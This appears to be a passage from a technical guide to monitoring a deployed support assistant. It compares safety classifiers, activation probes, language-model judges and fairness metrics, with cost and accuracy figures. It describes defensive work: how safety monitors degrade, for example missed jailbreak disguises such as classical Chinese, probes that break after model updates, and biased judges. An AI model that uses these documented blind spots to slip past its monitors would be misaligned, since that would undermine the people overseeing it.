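
Text classifiers need no activations from the monitored model, so they work with any supplier. Four kinds are useful for the support assistant:

- A toxicity classifier reads a message and estimates whether it is insulting, hateful or threatening.
- A policy classifier reads the question, the answer or both, and decides whether they fall into a forbidden category such as help with violence. Some also report whether the assistant refused.
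- A prompt-injection classifier reads text from outside, such as a retrieved web page, and looks for instructions aimed at the model.
- A groundedness classifier reads the passages and the answer, and marks what the passages don't support.

Developers usually start from an existing small language model and adjust its weights on labelled examples. LettuceDetect was trained on thousands of answers in which people had marked the unsupported words. The Chinese security company Sangfor trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy classifier on about 200,000 records in two languages, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). Sangfor's security staff created most of the records to suit clients' requirements, and the rest came from public benchmarks.

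Larger models can replace the human labellers. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four models mark the errors in solutions to mathematics problems. They combined the marks, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with a trusted set, and trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token. On one set of problems, the smallest detector reached an F1 of 0.64 for locating the wrong tokens, compared with 0.55 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than 50 times as large.

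However, the small detector raised more false alarms. It marked about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. On a harder set, it marked 11%. Two other language models labeled the test data, so the scores measure agreement with those models.

A small classifier is cheap to run. At 81 ms per answer, scoring a million answers a day takes 22.5 hours of one A100's time. If an hour costs $2, that is $45 a day, compared with $340 for the cheapest judge in the earlier price table. The company would need more than one chip at busy times and would have to pay engineers to keep the classifier running.

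### Reasoning without writing it out

Some policy classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a label, which improves accuracy but takes time. GuardReasoner-8B, for example, writes about 269 tokens of reasoning for each decision. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this text by training GuardReasoner further in stages. Each stage replaces one part of the written reasoning with internal steps in which the model feeds its activations back into itself. The 8-billion-parameter version takes fewer than two such steps on average and then writes a short label.

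The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for recognising harmful requests, averaged over several benchmarks.

| Classifier | F1 for requests | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 68.8 | 29 ms |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 74 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD, 1B | 79.3 | 27 ms |
| REALGUARD, 8B | 82.8 | 57 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B, strict | 76.6 | 54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B, loose | 83.7 | 54 ms |

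REALGUARD cut the time from 792 to 57 ms and raised F1 from 81.0 to 82.8. Liu and colleagues processed inputs in batches of eight, so a customer may wait longer than 57 ms for a single check. Qwen3Guard, which uses no reasoning, does slightly better on requests in its loose setting, but REALGUARD has the highest average when detection of refusals and harmful answers is included.

The two Qwen3Guard rows describe the same model. It has a middle category for controversial content, which the strict setting treats as unsafe and the loose setting treats as safe. Switching between the settings changes F1 by seven points, more than the difference between most of the classifiers in the table. The support company should therefore compare a classifier's definitions with its own policy before it compares scores.

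For audits, a separate decoder can write an explanation of a REALGUARD decision in about 245 ms. A language model judged up to 88% of these explanations acceptable. They can help a person review a flag, but they do not prove why the classifier raised it, because a second model writes them.

### When the model, the topics or the language change

A probe is trained on one model's activations, so changing the model can break the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, then ran the same probes on altered versions of the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal data degraded most and probes for refusals least.

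Duan repaired the probes without new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a conversion from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, but a case counted as repaired if the probe regained half of its lost performance or reached an AUROC of 0.70, which is a low bar. The study did not cover replacing the model with a different one. If the replacement's activations have a different length, the old probe's weights don't fit them.

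Even small technical changes are worth checking. During development, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training. Text classifiers and observer probes keep working when the support company changes its assistant's model, although the new model may make different kinds of mistakes.

New topics affect every trained scorer. Sangfor deployed its classifier on 30 March 2026, and by June the company had singled out six threats that the classifier had missed. Three were new disguises, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were harmful subjects that the training had not covered, such as help with gambling. Sangfor retrained the classifier for each. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that a small multilingual classifier in a safety-classification contest scored 0.83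 on its developers' validation data but 0.45 on the test data. Unlike the test data, the validation data resembled the training data.

Classifiers also need to be tested in each language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) added examples from one language with little training data to a harm classifier that reads activations. With Gemma, F1 was about 0.91 for both the added language and other languages with little training data. With Llama, it was 0.80 for the added language and 0.63 for the others. Training on all the languages at once is safer where the data exist. *IndicGuard* (2026), a text classifier for 11 languages, reached an average F1 of 0.88 with little variation between languages.

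None of these declines triggers an error message. A classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% looks the same to its operator until labels arrive (*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, 2026). The support company therefore has to keep labelling a small sample of its traffic after the scorer goes live.

### Thresholds from the wrong data

A scorer can rank answers well and still flag far too many if its threshold comes from unsuitable data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) on detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a tidy collection of written instructions. A linear probe on Llama-2 then flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. At the support assistant's volume, that would mean about 196,000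 wrong flags a day instead of 49,500.

Resetting the threshold on real prompts reduced false positives to an acceptable level, but it also showed that the detectors missed most attacks of some kinds despite a high AUROC. The number of examples also matters. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 of the tidy prompts, so a threshold for a 1% false positive rate would depend on the two highest scores.

The support company should score several thousand of its own recent answers, have employees review the highest-scoring ones and remove the real failures, and set the threshold so that 1% of the remaining answers score above it. It should repeat this whenever the assistant or the scorer changes.

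This requires finely graded scores, which classifiers that write out their reasoning may not provide. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of such a classifier's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity. A classifier that gave only a label had well-spread scores, and its stated confidence was off by 4.3 percentage points on average.

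### The five criteria

All of these scorers need labelled examples for training and for setting thresholds. The table shows what they need and provide at run time.

| Criterion | Probe on the assistant's own model | Grounding probe on an observer | Groundedness classifier | Policy or toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Activations | Retrieved passages | Retrieved passages | None |
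| Cost | Close to nothing | One pass through a second model | Low | Low |
| Latency | Negligible | 60 to 198 ms | 53 to 81 ms | About 30 to 75 ms without written reasoning |
| Accuracy in production | Good enough for a first stage, weak for invented facts | Best ranking of the groundedness scorers here, less reliable on dialogue | Slightly lower | Good on familiar topics, poor on new ones |
| Interpretability | Can highlight tokens, but gives no reason | One number for the whole answer | Marks the unsupported words | Names a category |

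The groundedness classifier is the best place to start for the support company, which rents its model. It takes little enough compute to run on every answer, and an employee who sees "60 days" highlighted next to the current returns page knows what to check. The observer probe is worth adding if a trial on the company's own conversations shows a clear gain. A policy classifier can run inline on all traffic, with a threshold high enough to block only clear cases. Companies that run their own model should add a probe as the first stage of a cascade, but should not let the probe block answers by itself.

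## Scores from language-model judges

A judge can score a new property as soon as someone describes it in words, whereas a trained classifier detects only the kinds of failure that its labelled examples cover. The support company could start checking whether its assistant pressures customers into buying extended warranties, without first labelling thousands of answers. But skipping the labelling also makes it easy to use a judge without knowing how often it is wrong.

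### What happens in a judge call

A judge call has five parts:

1. The *instructions* describe the property and explain what counts as a failure.
2. The *material* is the text to score, usually the customer's question, the retrieved passages and the assistant's answer.
3. The *scale* lists the permitted results, such as yes or no, three labels, or whole numbers from 1 to 10.
4. The *output* is the judge's reply, which may contain an explanation as well as the score.
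5. In *parsing*, a program finds the score in the reply and saves it.

Parsing a judge's reply can fail surprisingly often. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the better of two answers, but a program could not read a verdict from about 24% of its free-text replies. Ayyagari then switched to a setting that allowed only permitted labels. Scores can also be missing because the supplier's content filter refuses the material, as happened in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026). In safety monitoring, the refused conversations may be the ones that matter most, so the company should count missing scores separately rather than drop them.

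The judge's scoring scale affects which thresholds are possible. If 200,000 answers a day get a 7 out of 10, raising the cut-off from 7 to 8 flags all of them. A few labels that each map to an action, such as "send", "review" and "block", are easier to use.

### A groundedness score, claim by claim

A judge can score groundedness in one call, but many tools split the answer into claims first. Helmer and colleagues list seven metrics that extract claims and compute a ratio from the number of correct ones. Suppose the assistant writes: "You can return the headphones within 60 days of delivery if the box is unopened. Return postage is free. We refund your original payment method within five days."

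*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) first prompts a language model to split an answer into claims, keeping dates, quantities and negations, and separating any two statements that could get different labels. With a second prompt, the model compares each claim with the retrieved passages and gives it one of three labels.

| Claim | Retrieved passages | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The return period is 60 days from delivery | 30 days | Contradicted |
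| The box must be unopened | Same condition | Supported |
| Return postage is free | Nothing about postage | Not enough information |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | Same | Supported |
| The refund takes up to five days | Same | Supported |

The last step is a division:

Groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims = 3/5 = 0.6

Splitting an answer into claims usually works. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense without their context. Leaving a compound statement whole is a more harmful mistake. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models tend to accept such statements on partial evidence. If the first two claims above stayed together and passed because the box condition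 is right, the score would rise to 3/4 and the record would no longer show the wrong return period.

Some answers, such as a request for an order number, contain no claims. The splitting prompt in *VeriGraph* (2026) returns an empty list for these, so the score becomes 0/0. If 20% of answers have no claims and the rest average 0.9, a dashboard shows 0.92 if it counts the answers without claims as 1, and 0.72 if it counts them as 0. The company should leave these answers out of the average.

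An answer with more claims gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Averaging Bias* (2026) found about five claims per sentence in two sets of summaries, so a three-sentence answer could have 15. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, 26% of fully grounded 15-claim answers will have at least one claim rejected (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Checking each claim in its own call also takes 16 calls, including the one that splits the answer into claims. Checking all the claims in one call is cheaper, but the company should test whether it reduces accuracy.

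A claim can also be unsupported but true. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) describes a model that correctly named a neighbourhood although the name was not in the text it had received. Free postage may likewise be real company policy that the search missed. The company should count claims that the text contradicts separately from claims that the text gives too little information to judge, because contradictions usually indicate a problem with the model, while missing information often indicates a problem with the search.

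The ratio weights every claim equally. If the assistant added five correct sentences about packaging, the score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 even though the 60-day error remained. Leaving things out also raises the score. An answer that gave only the payment method would get 1/1. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) corrects for omissions in race commentary by also measuring the share of relevant facts that the model stated correctly. Race telemetry supplies a full list of those facts, but nobody has such a list for a new customer question. For alarms, the company should ignore the ratio and flag any answer with a contradicted claim.

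### G-Eval, decision trees and agent judges

In G-Eval, a method from 2023, the model turns the user's criterion into a list of evaluation steps, follows them and fills in a score. The original version then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one:

Score = Σ p(s) × s

If the judge model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the G-Eval score is their weighted average, 4.1. This method produces finer scores than whole numbers, but it requires token probabilities. The score also depends heavily on how the judge interprets the criterion, as Helmer and colleagues point out, so two companies that both report a G-Eval score for "helpfulness" may be measuring different things.

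A decision-tree judge, which the testing tool DeepEval calls DAG, replaces the broad criterion with a series of narrow questions. For the support assistant, the first could be "Does the answer state a return period?" If it does, the next is "Do the passages give the same period?" Each path ends in a fixed score, so the model never has to produce a number, and an engineer can see which question decided the result. The judge can still answer a question incorrectly. If a path has three questions and the judge answers each correctly 95% of the time, it gets all three right about 86% of the time.

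Judges for agents score tool calls as well as text. Some check one step at a time, much like ordinary software tests. Others read the whole sequence, called a trajectory, and assess whether the agent used suitable tools with the right inputs in the right order. For a refund, the judge would receive the customer's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the log of every call and result. Rules are better at checking whether the customer's order exists and whether the agent checked eligibility before issuing the refund. A judge is more useful for questions no rule can settle, such as whether the customer wanted a refund or a replacement.

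### Why most tools use judges

A language-model judge can score the answer to a new question without being given the correct one, and the same software can measure almost any property if the prompt is changed. A tool maker can therefore add a metric in an afternoon. Helmer and colleagues found that monitoring tools offer judge-based metrics much more often than other kinds. Few of these metrics cover explainability or transparency, probably because a judge receives only instructions and text, which don't show how the monitored model produced its answer.

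### Agreement with people

The simplest test of a judge is the share of cases in which it agrees with human graders, but this number can be very misleading. If 1% of answers are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with the graders 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the judge and the graders agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, and 0 for the judge that passes everything, because its p_o and p_e are both 0.99.

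In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgements, most of them choices between two answers. On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, explains only part of it, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out and kappa seems to include.

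On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa varied much more, from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge's rank on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge support answers.

A monitor also scores one answer at a time, which is a different task from choosing between two. *How2Everything* (2026), by Chang, Lo and colleagues, tested five large models on detecting critical failures in step-by-step instructions, such as a missing legal waiting period. The models' judgments matched those of the majority of human graders on 76.5% to 83.0% of 200 examples. The models were given a reference procedure for comparison, which isn't available for live traffic.

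Small judge models can do much worse. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, ran four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a laptop to check answers against European rules on privacy, transparency and similar matters. They agreed with the expected yes-or-no answers 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Some marked answers as compliant by default, even when their written reason described a violation. The test had only 49 cases, so the ranking of the four models means little, but none was close to reliable.

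Judges can also rank answers similarly and still differ in how strict they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade student essays. On a Portuguese exam with a scale of 0 to 1,000, each judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. A threshold chosen for one judge could be wrong for another. Adjusting each judge's scores using 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that adjustment could remove.

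### Variation between runs

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Operators reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting it to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. Verdicts changed in 0.13% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in up to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly in roughly one comparison in eight, where the verdict flipped about 40% of the time. Gemini's overall ranking of models barely changed.

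Averages are similarly stable in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration. GPT-4o Mini scored 200 examples per task ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Random variation therefore matters little for a daily dashboard, but it can affect whether one customer's answer passes the check.

Averaging scores from several calls reduces the variation but does not correct a judge that is consistently wrong. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough for a stable essay score, but in most tests the judges matched human scores less well than a second trained grader did. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the two judges with the largest bias towards the first or second answer were also among the most repeatable.

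### Wording and order

A slightly longer, more specific prompt can make a judge more accurate. Lail and Markham added one sentence to a generic prompt, for example telling the judge to focus on whether the mathematical steps are correct. GPT-5.4 then picked the best of four answers 74.7% of the time, up from 71.7%. The gain came largely from the questions on mathematics and safety.

Changes to the prompt that should make no difference can also affect the results. Agreement fell by up to 25 percentage points when Dussert changed the order of the four questions asked about each answer. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions, the order of the judges from harsh to lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. The support company should therefore treat the prompt as part of the metric, storing each version and testing every edit on answers that people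 have already graded.

### Preference for the judge's own style

A judge may favour text from its own model or from related models. This bias is hard to measure because those answers may really be better, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adjusts for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to a familiar style or choice of evidence.

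Dussert found no such preference when judges filled in yes-or-no checklists, but that comparison used only 48 prompts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier work in which the preference persisted even when the criteria were fully objective. A constant bias would raise the support assistant's scores without hiding a decline. But if the company replaces its assistant with a model related to the judge, the scores could rise even though the answers are no better. The company should use a judge from a different supplier, or have people grade answers from both the old and new assistants.

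### When the supplier updates the judge

A new version of the judge can change every score while the assistant stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and switching to the newer judge shifted the essay scores in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Keeping the same version of the judge helps only while the supplier makes it available, and one of Sunkavalli's judges became inaccessible during the study.

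Newer judges are not reliably stricter or better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain between successive releases of the MiniMax models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight models gave the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal. Its average score alone would have suggested only that it was more lenient than the older version. On 48 code reviews, Mistral-Small 3.2's scores still separated good work from bad.

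Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before any switch, with a different response to each result:

- If nearly all the scores are the same, do not use the new judge for this task.
- If the order of the answers has changed by more than ordinary variation, rescore the old answers with the new judge.
- If all the scores have only moved up or down, adjust the threshold.

The company also has to notice changes that the supplier does not announce. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) regularly sends the judge a fixed set of answers with human labels, called anchors. Because the anchors stay the same, a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method correctly attributed a real version change to the judge in all 60 runs. Sunkavalli needed only 20 essays to detect four of the five version changes, but would have needed about 100 to detect the smallest. The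 support company should choose anchors that include many bad answers, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about two bad ones.

### Cheaper judges through training: SAGE

Apart from sampling and cascades, the company can save money by training a small judge to imitate a large one. Le, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this at LinkedIn, where the judge grades from 0 to 4 how well a search result matches a query. They worked in four steps:

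1. Product experts wrote a grading policy and graded a few hundred examples.
2. OpenAI's o3, the teacher, graded the same examples. The experts examined the disagreements, then corrected the policy, the prompt or their own grades.
3. The teacher graded 312,000 further examples.
4. The engineers trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the student, on those grades.

The target was a kappa of at least 0.7 with the experts, weighted to give partial credit for near misses. The student model reached 0.72 for job search and 0.73 for people search, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 for the teacher model and 0.78 and 0.83 among the experts. The teacher cost 92 times as much per grade as the student, and the cheapest human graders would have cost 154 times as much. The student's lower cost lets LinkedIn run tens of millions of gradings a day.

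The student also detected a failure that user behaviour did not reveal. During one incident, the share of poor matches in the top ten results rose by 40% in a week, while the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications hardly changed.

The kappa values may be somewhat inflated. The first improvement in people search, from 0.67 to 0.71, came from correcting human grades that the teacher had disputed. Those corrections may all have been right, but nobody looked as closely at the grades the experts and the teacher agreed on, so any mistakes they shared would have remained. Relevance is also a narrower property than the correctness of a free-text answer. The support company could copy the method, but it should measure the student on fresh examples that weren't used to revise the policy.

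### Judges as programs: PAJAMA

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) use a large model only once, to write the grading rules as code. Their system, PAJAMA, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs that score features such as whether an answer stays on topic. It tested the programs on 500 labelled examples, kept fewer than 20 and combined their votes. When the votes are split, the system can pass the case to an ordinary language-model judge.

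Across five datasets, the programs picked the better of two answers 78.1% of the time. They matched a judge with 13 billion parameters while processing 47 times as many cases a second. The best judge, GPT-5 with reasoning, reached 85.7%. Passing uncertain cases to a 7-billion-parameter judge was 5 points more accurate than using that judge alone, and 2.9 times as fast.

These programs would not suit the support company's main problem. They compare two answers, but a monitor usually has only one. They also receive the question and the answer without the retrieved passages, and features such as topic and wording can't show whether "60 days" is correct. The approach is more promising for tone, structure and completeness, where an engineer can read the code and fix a bad rule.

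### Repeated calls where they help most

A company that averages several calls per answer can save money by not repeating every judgement equally often. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, give the next call to the answer with the largest value of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of its scores and n is the number of calls so far. With a budget of B calls, answer i ends up with about:

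n_i = B × σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

Suppose three answers have variances of 4, 1 and 1, and the company can make 12 calls. With four calls each, the first answer would have a standard error of √(4/4) = 1. The rule assigns 8, 2 and 2 calls, which gives all three a standard error of about 0.71. Equal allocation would need 24 calls to get every standard error that low. Because the variances are unknown, the full method first estimates them with a few calls on every answer. In experiments, it reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half the calls.

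The method treats the judge's average score as the true score, so it removes noise but not bias. The initial calls also make it too expensive to run on a million answers a day, though it could work well for grading the anchors or comparing two versions of the assistant.

High variance in a judge's scores is a poor guide to which answers need a better judge. In tests by Lail and Markham, who work for a company that sells judging tools, it predicted a small judge's errors with an AUROC of only 0.60. Giving the small judge a specific criterion and averaging eight of its scores worked better, matching a large judge with eight scores at about a quarter of the cost. However, their test counts ties as errors, and averaging breaks ties, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a monitor that compares one answer with a threshold.

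### Should a judge be the main runtime metric?

The best argument for judges is that no other automatic method can assess the meaning of an answer for so many properties without correct answers or a large training set. LinkedIn's incident shows that judges can reveal failures that don't show in user behaviour. However, a prompt produces a number for any property, whether or not the number is accurate, so a company that switches on a vendor's ten default judges has no evidence that any of their scores are right. Le and colleagues needed several rounds of expert review to get good agreement on one property in one product.

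A judge is itself an unreliable language model. Its scores are sensitive to wording, and its supplier can change it. Comparing its scores with human grades on a set of examples largely addresses these problems, because it makes the errors and changes measurable. The alternatives are also imperfect, since human graders disagree and trained classifiers become less accurate when the traffic changes.

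A more serious problem is that the judge, like the assistant, cannot tell when a document is outdated. Neither a better prompt nor repeated calls can fix this. The company needs information from outside the exchange, either from a source such as a rule that looks up the current policy or from employees who grade a sample of answers against it.

### The five criteria

The table assumes one call per answer and the autumn 2026 prices for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

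| Criterion | Inline | Asynchronous, all traffic | Asynchronous, 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Retrieved passages, plus graded anchors to check the judge | Same | Same |
| Cost | Bearable for a small judge or a small share of answers | About $340 to $6,850 a day | About $3 to $70 a day |
| Latency | Acceptable only for a fast judge that returns a label | No wait for the customer | No wait for the customer |
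| Accuracy in production | Too many false flags to block ordinary answers | Good enough to choose answers for review | Good enough for trends, and for rates after correction with human grades |
| Interpretability | A label | Can list the unsupported claims | Can list the unsupported claims |

Judges work best on a sample of traffic. The company can afford to run a strong judge that checks each claim in the sampled answers, and individual mistakes matter less because nobody blocks an answer based on one verdict. Scoring all traffic asynchronously is worthwhile if someone will review the flagged answers or contact the affected customers, and the best choice for this is a small judge that the company has trained on its own policy.

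Inline use of a judge should be limited to answers with expensive consequences, such as refunds. Even a judge that caught 80% of failures and wrongly flagged only 5% of acceptable answers would flag 57,500 answers a day, of which 49,500 would be fine. For a refund, a false flag means a short wait while an employee checks the case. For ordinary questions, using the judge inline would mean withholding tens of thousands of good answers to stop 8,000 bad ones.

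## Fairness, robustness, privacy and explanation metrics

A customer can get a polite, grounded and correct answer about returns while customers of another nationality get worse answers to the same question, and nobody can see this from the answer alone. Fairness metrics compare answers across groups of users, robustness metrics compare answers across versions of an input, and one kind of privacy metric compares a model's output with the text it learned from. Explanations compare the answer with what the model would have done with an altered prompt. The log usually holds only one side of each comparison, so the operator has to find or create the other.

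### Gaps between groups

The simplest fairness metric is the rate of some outcome in one group minus the rate in another. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions for a bank that grants loans, and each has an equivalent for the support assistant's refund decisions.

- *Demographic parity* compares approval rates. If the assistant approves 60% of requests from group A and 50% from group B, the gap is 10 percentage points.
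- *Disparate impact* divides one rate by the other, which here gives 50/60, or 0.83.
- *Equal opportunity* compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval. If the assistant approves 95% of the valid requests in both groups, this gap is zero.

All three results can be true at once, for example if customers in group B more often request refunds after the return period has ended. Equal opportunity suits refunds best because the policy determines which requests are valid, but someone has to check whether each request was valid, including the refused ones.

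The company also needs to know each customer's demographic group, but it seldom does. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports that in October 2024 even ChatGPT, which can store personal details, had access to the user's name in only about 15% of a user's chats. A first name gives only a rough indication of gender or ethnicity, and almost none of disability. Customers who reveal their group may also differ from those who don't.

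### Monitoring a gap on a stream

Where the labels exist, the calculation itself is easy. The monitors built by Henzinger and colleagues read decisions one at a time and update an estimate of the gap after each. For demographic parity, the monitor records 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, pairs one decision from each group, subtracts, and averages the differences. It also gives a margin of error:

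ε = √( σ² / (2t) × ln(2/δ) )

Here t is the number of pairs, δ is the accepted probability of error, and σ is the width of the range of possible differences. That range runs from −1 to 1, so σ is 2. The monitor needs about 74,000 pairs for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence.

Suppose the assistant decides 10,000 refund requests a day, the company knows the customer's group for 15% of them, and a fifth of those customers belong to the smaller group. The company then has 300 usable decisions a day from the smaller group, so the measurement takes about eight months. The formula is cautious because it holds for any approval rate. For rare events, it requires far more data than ordinary statistical approximations do.

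The monitor's updates took 13 to 54 microseconds on average in tests on simulated lending and college admissions, so computation isn't an obstacle, but hidden information can be. In one simulation, the monitor had access to each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. It would have needed about a trillion observations to narrow the margin for demographic parity from 1 to 0.1, largely because it relied on a very cautious assumption about how long past events influence later ones.

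*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) points out that if a monitor's interval has a 95% chance of being right at each moment, it will almost certainly be wrong at some moment in an endless run. A company that acts the first time the dashboard shows a gap therefore needs wider intervals that hold at all times together. An average over the whole run also reacts slowly. If there was no gap for 100 days and a gap of three points opens today, the average moves by only 0.03 points, so the company should calculate the gap over a recent window.

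Public data can sometimes supply the stream. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool for writing and displaying such monitors and connects it to the European Union's database of moderation decisions by large online platforms. The missing labels remain the main problem for private support conversations.

### Counterfactual replay

An operator that doesn't know which groups its customers belong to can still test whether the model treats groups differently. In counterfactual replay, the operator resends a logged prompt with only the name or stated group changed and compares the answers. Social scientists have long tested people in the same way. In a 2004 experiment, fictitious job applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

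Eloundou and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the idea to 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users had written in late 2023 and early January 2024. The method had four steps:

1. Take the first message of a chat. Later messages can't be replayed, because the user might have written something else after a different first answer.
2. Generate one answer for a user with a name typical of group A and one for a user with a name typical of group B.
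3. Have a judge decide whether giving these answers to these groups would reflect a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would stereotypically go to which group.
4. Subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

Subtracting the share of pairs that reverse the stereotype from the share that match it removes the matches expected by chance. If a request for project ideas gets an engineering answer or an education answer at random, each half the time, for both men and women, a quarter of pairs will match the stereotype (engineering for the man, education for the woman) and a quarter will reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If women instead get the education answer 60% of the time and men still get it 50% of the time, 30% of pairs match and 20% reverse, so the net rate is 10%.

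The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% overall for the models tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. Answer quality did not differ significantly between genders or between racial groups. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still works for any assistant that receives the user's name.

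When the researchers showed the judge which group had received each answer, it rated almost any difference as harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. The judge's ratings then correlated strongly with people's ratings for gender, but less strongly for race.

Replay is affordable for the support company. Generating two answers and judging them twice, once in each order, costs about $0.028 at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, so replaying 10,000 logged questions costs about $280. Rules can do part of the comparison by checking whether both customers got the same return period and refund decision. A different greeting is harmless. The company must disable real refunds during the replay.

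### Later work on replay

Random variation can easily be mistaken for bias. *Position* (2026) therefore recommends paired prompts and controlled randomness to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the prompt. Eloundou and colleagues saw how sensitive answers are to wording when changing "5" to "some" in one request completely changed the kind of project that ChatGPT suggested.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) applies the test in a setting close to customer support, to a system that grades human agents from transcripts of their calls. The researchers changed the agent's name and the matching pronouns, used another prompt to check that the meaning was unchanged, and discarded variants that failed. The support company should run this test on its own judge. If changing a customer's name changes the groundedness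 score, a gap on the dashboard may come from the judge rather than the assistant.

A company that can't store customers' questions can generate pairs of test prompts instead. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a list of stereotypes and the groups they contrast, then uses a language model to write matching prompts in varied wording. People checked the list, but the prompts may differ from what real customers write.

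Replay has to be repeated after each model update because the effect of further training is hard to predict. Eloundou and colleagues found that biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. By contrast, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that rewarding only helpfulness in reinforcement learning increased bias on two tests. The two studies used different training and measures, so they don't contradict each other. The later paper also argues that multiple-choice tests miss bias in tone, which is one reason to replay whole answers.

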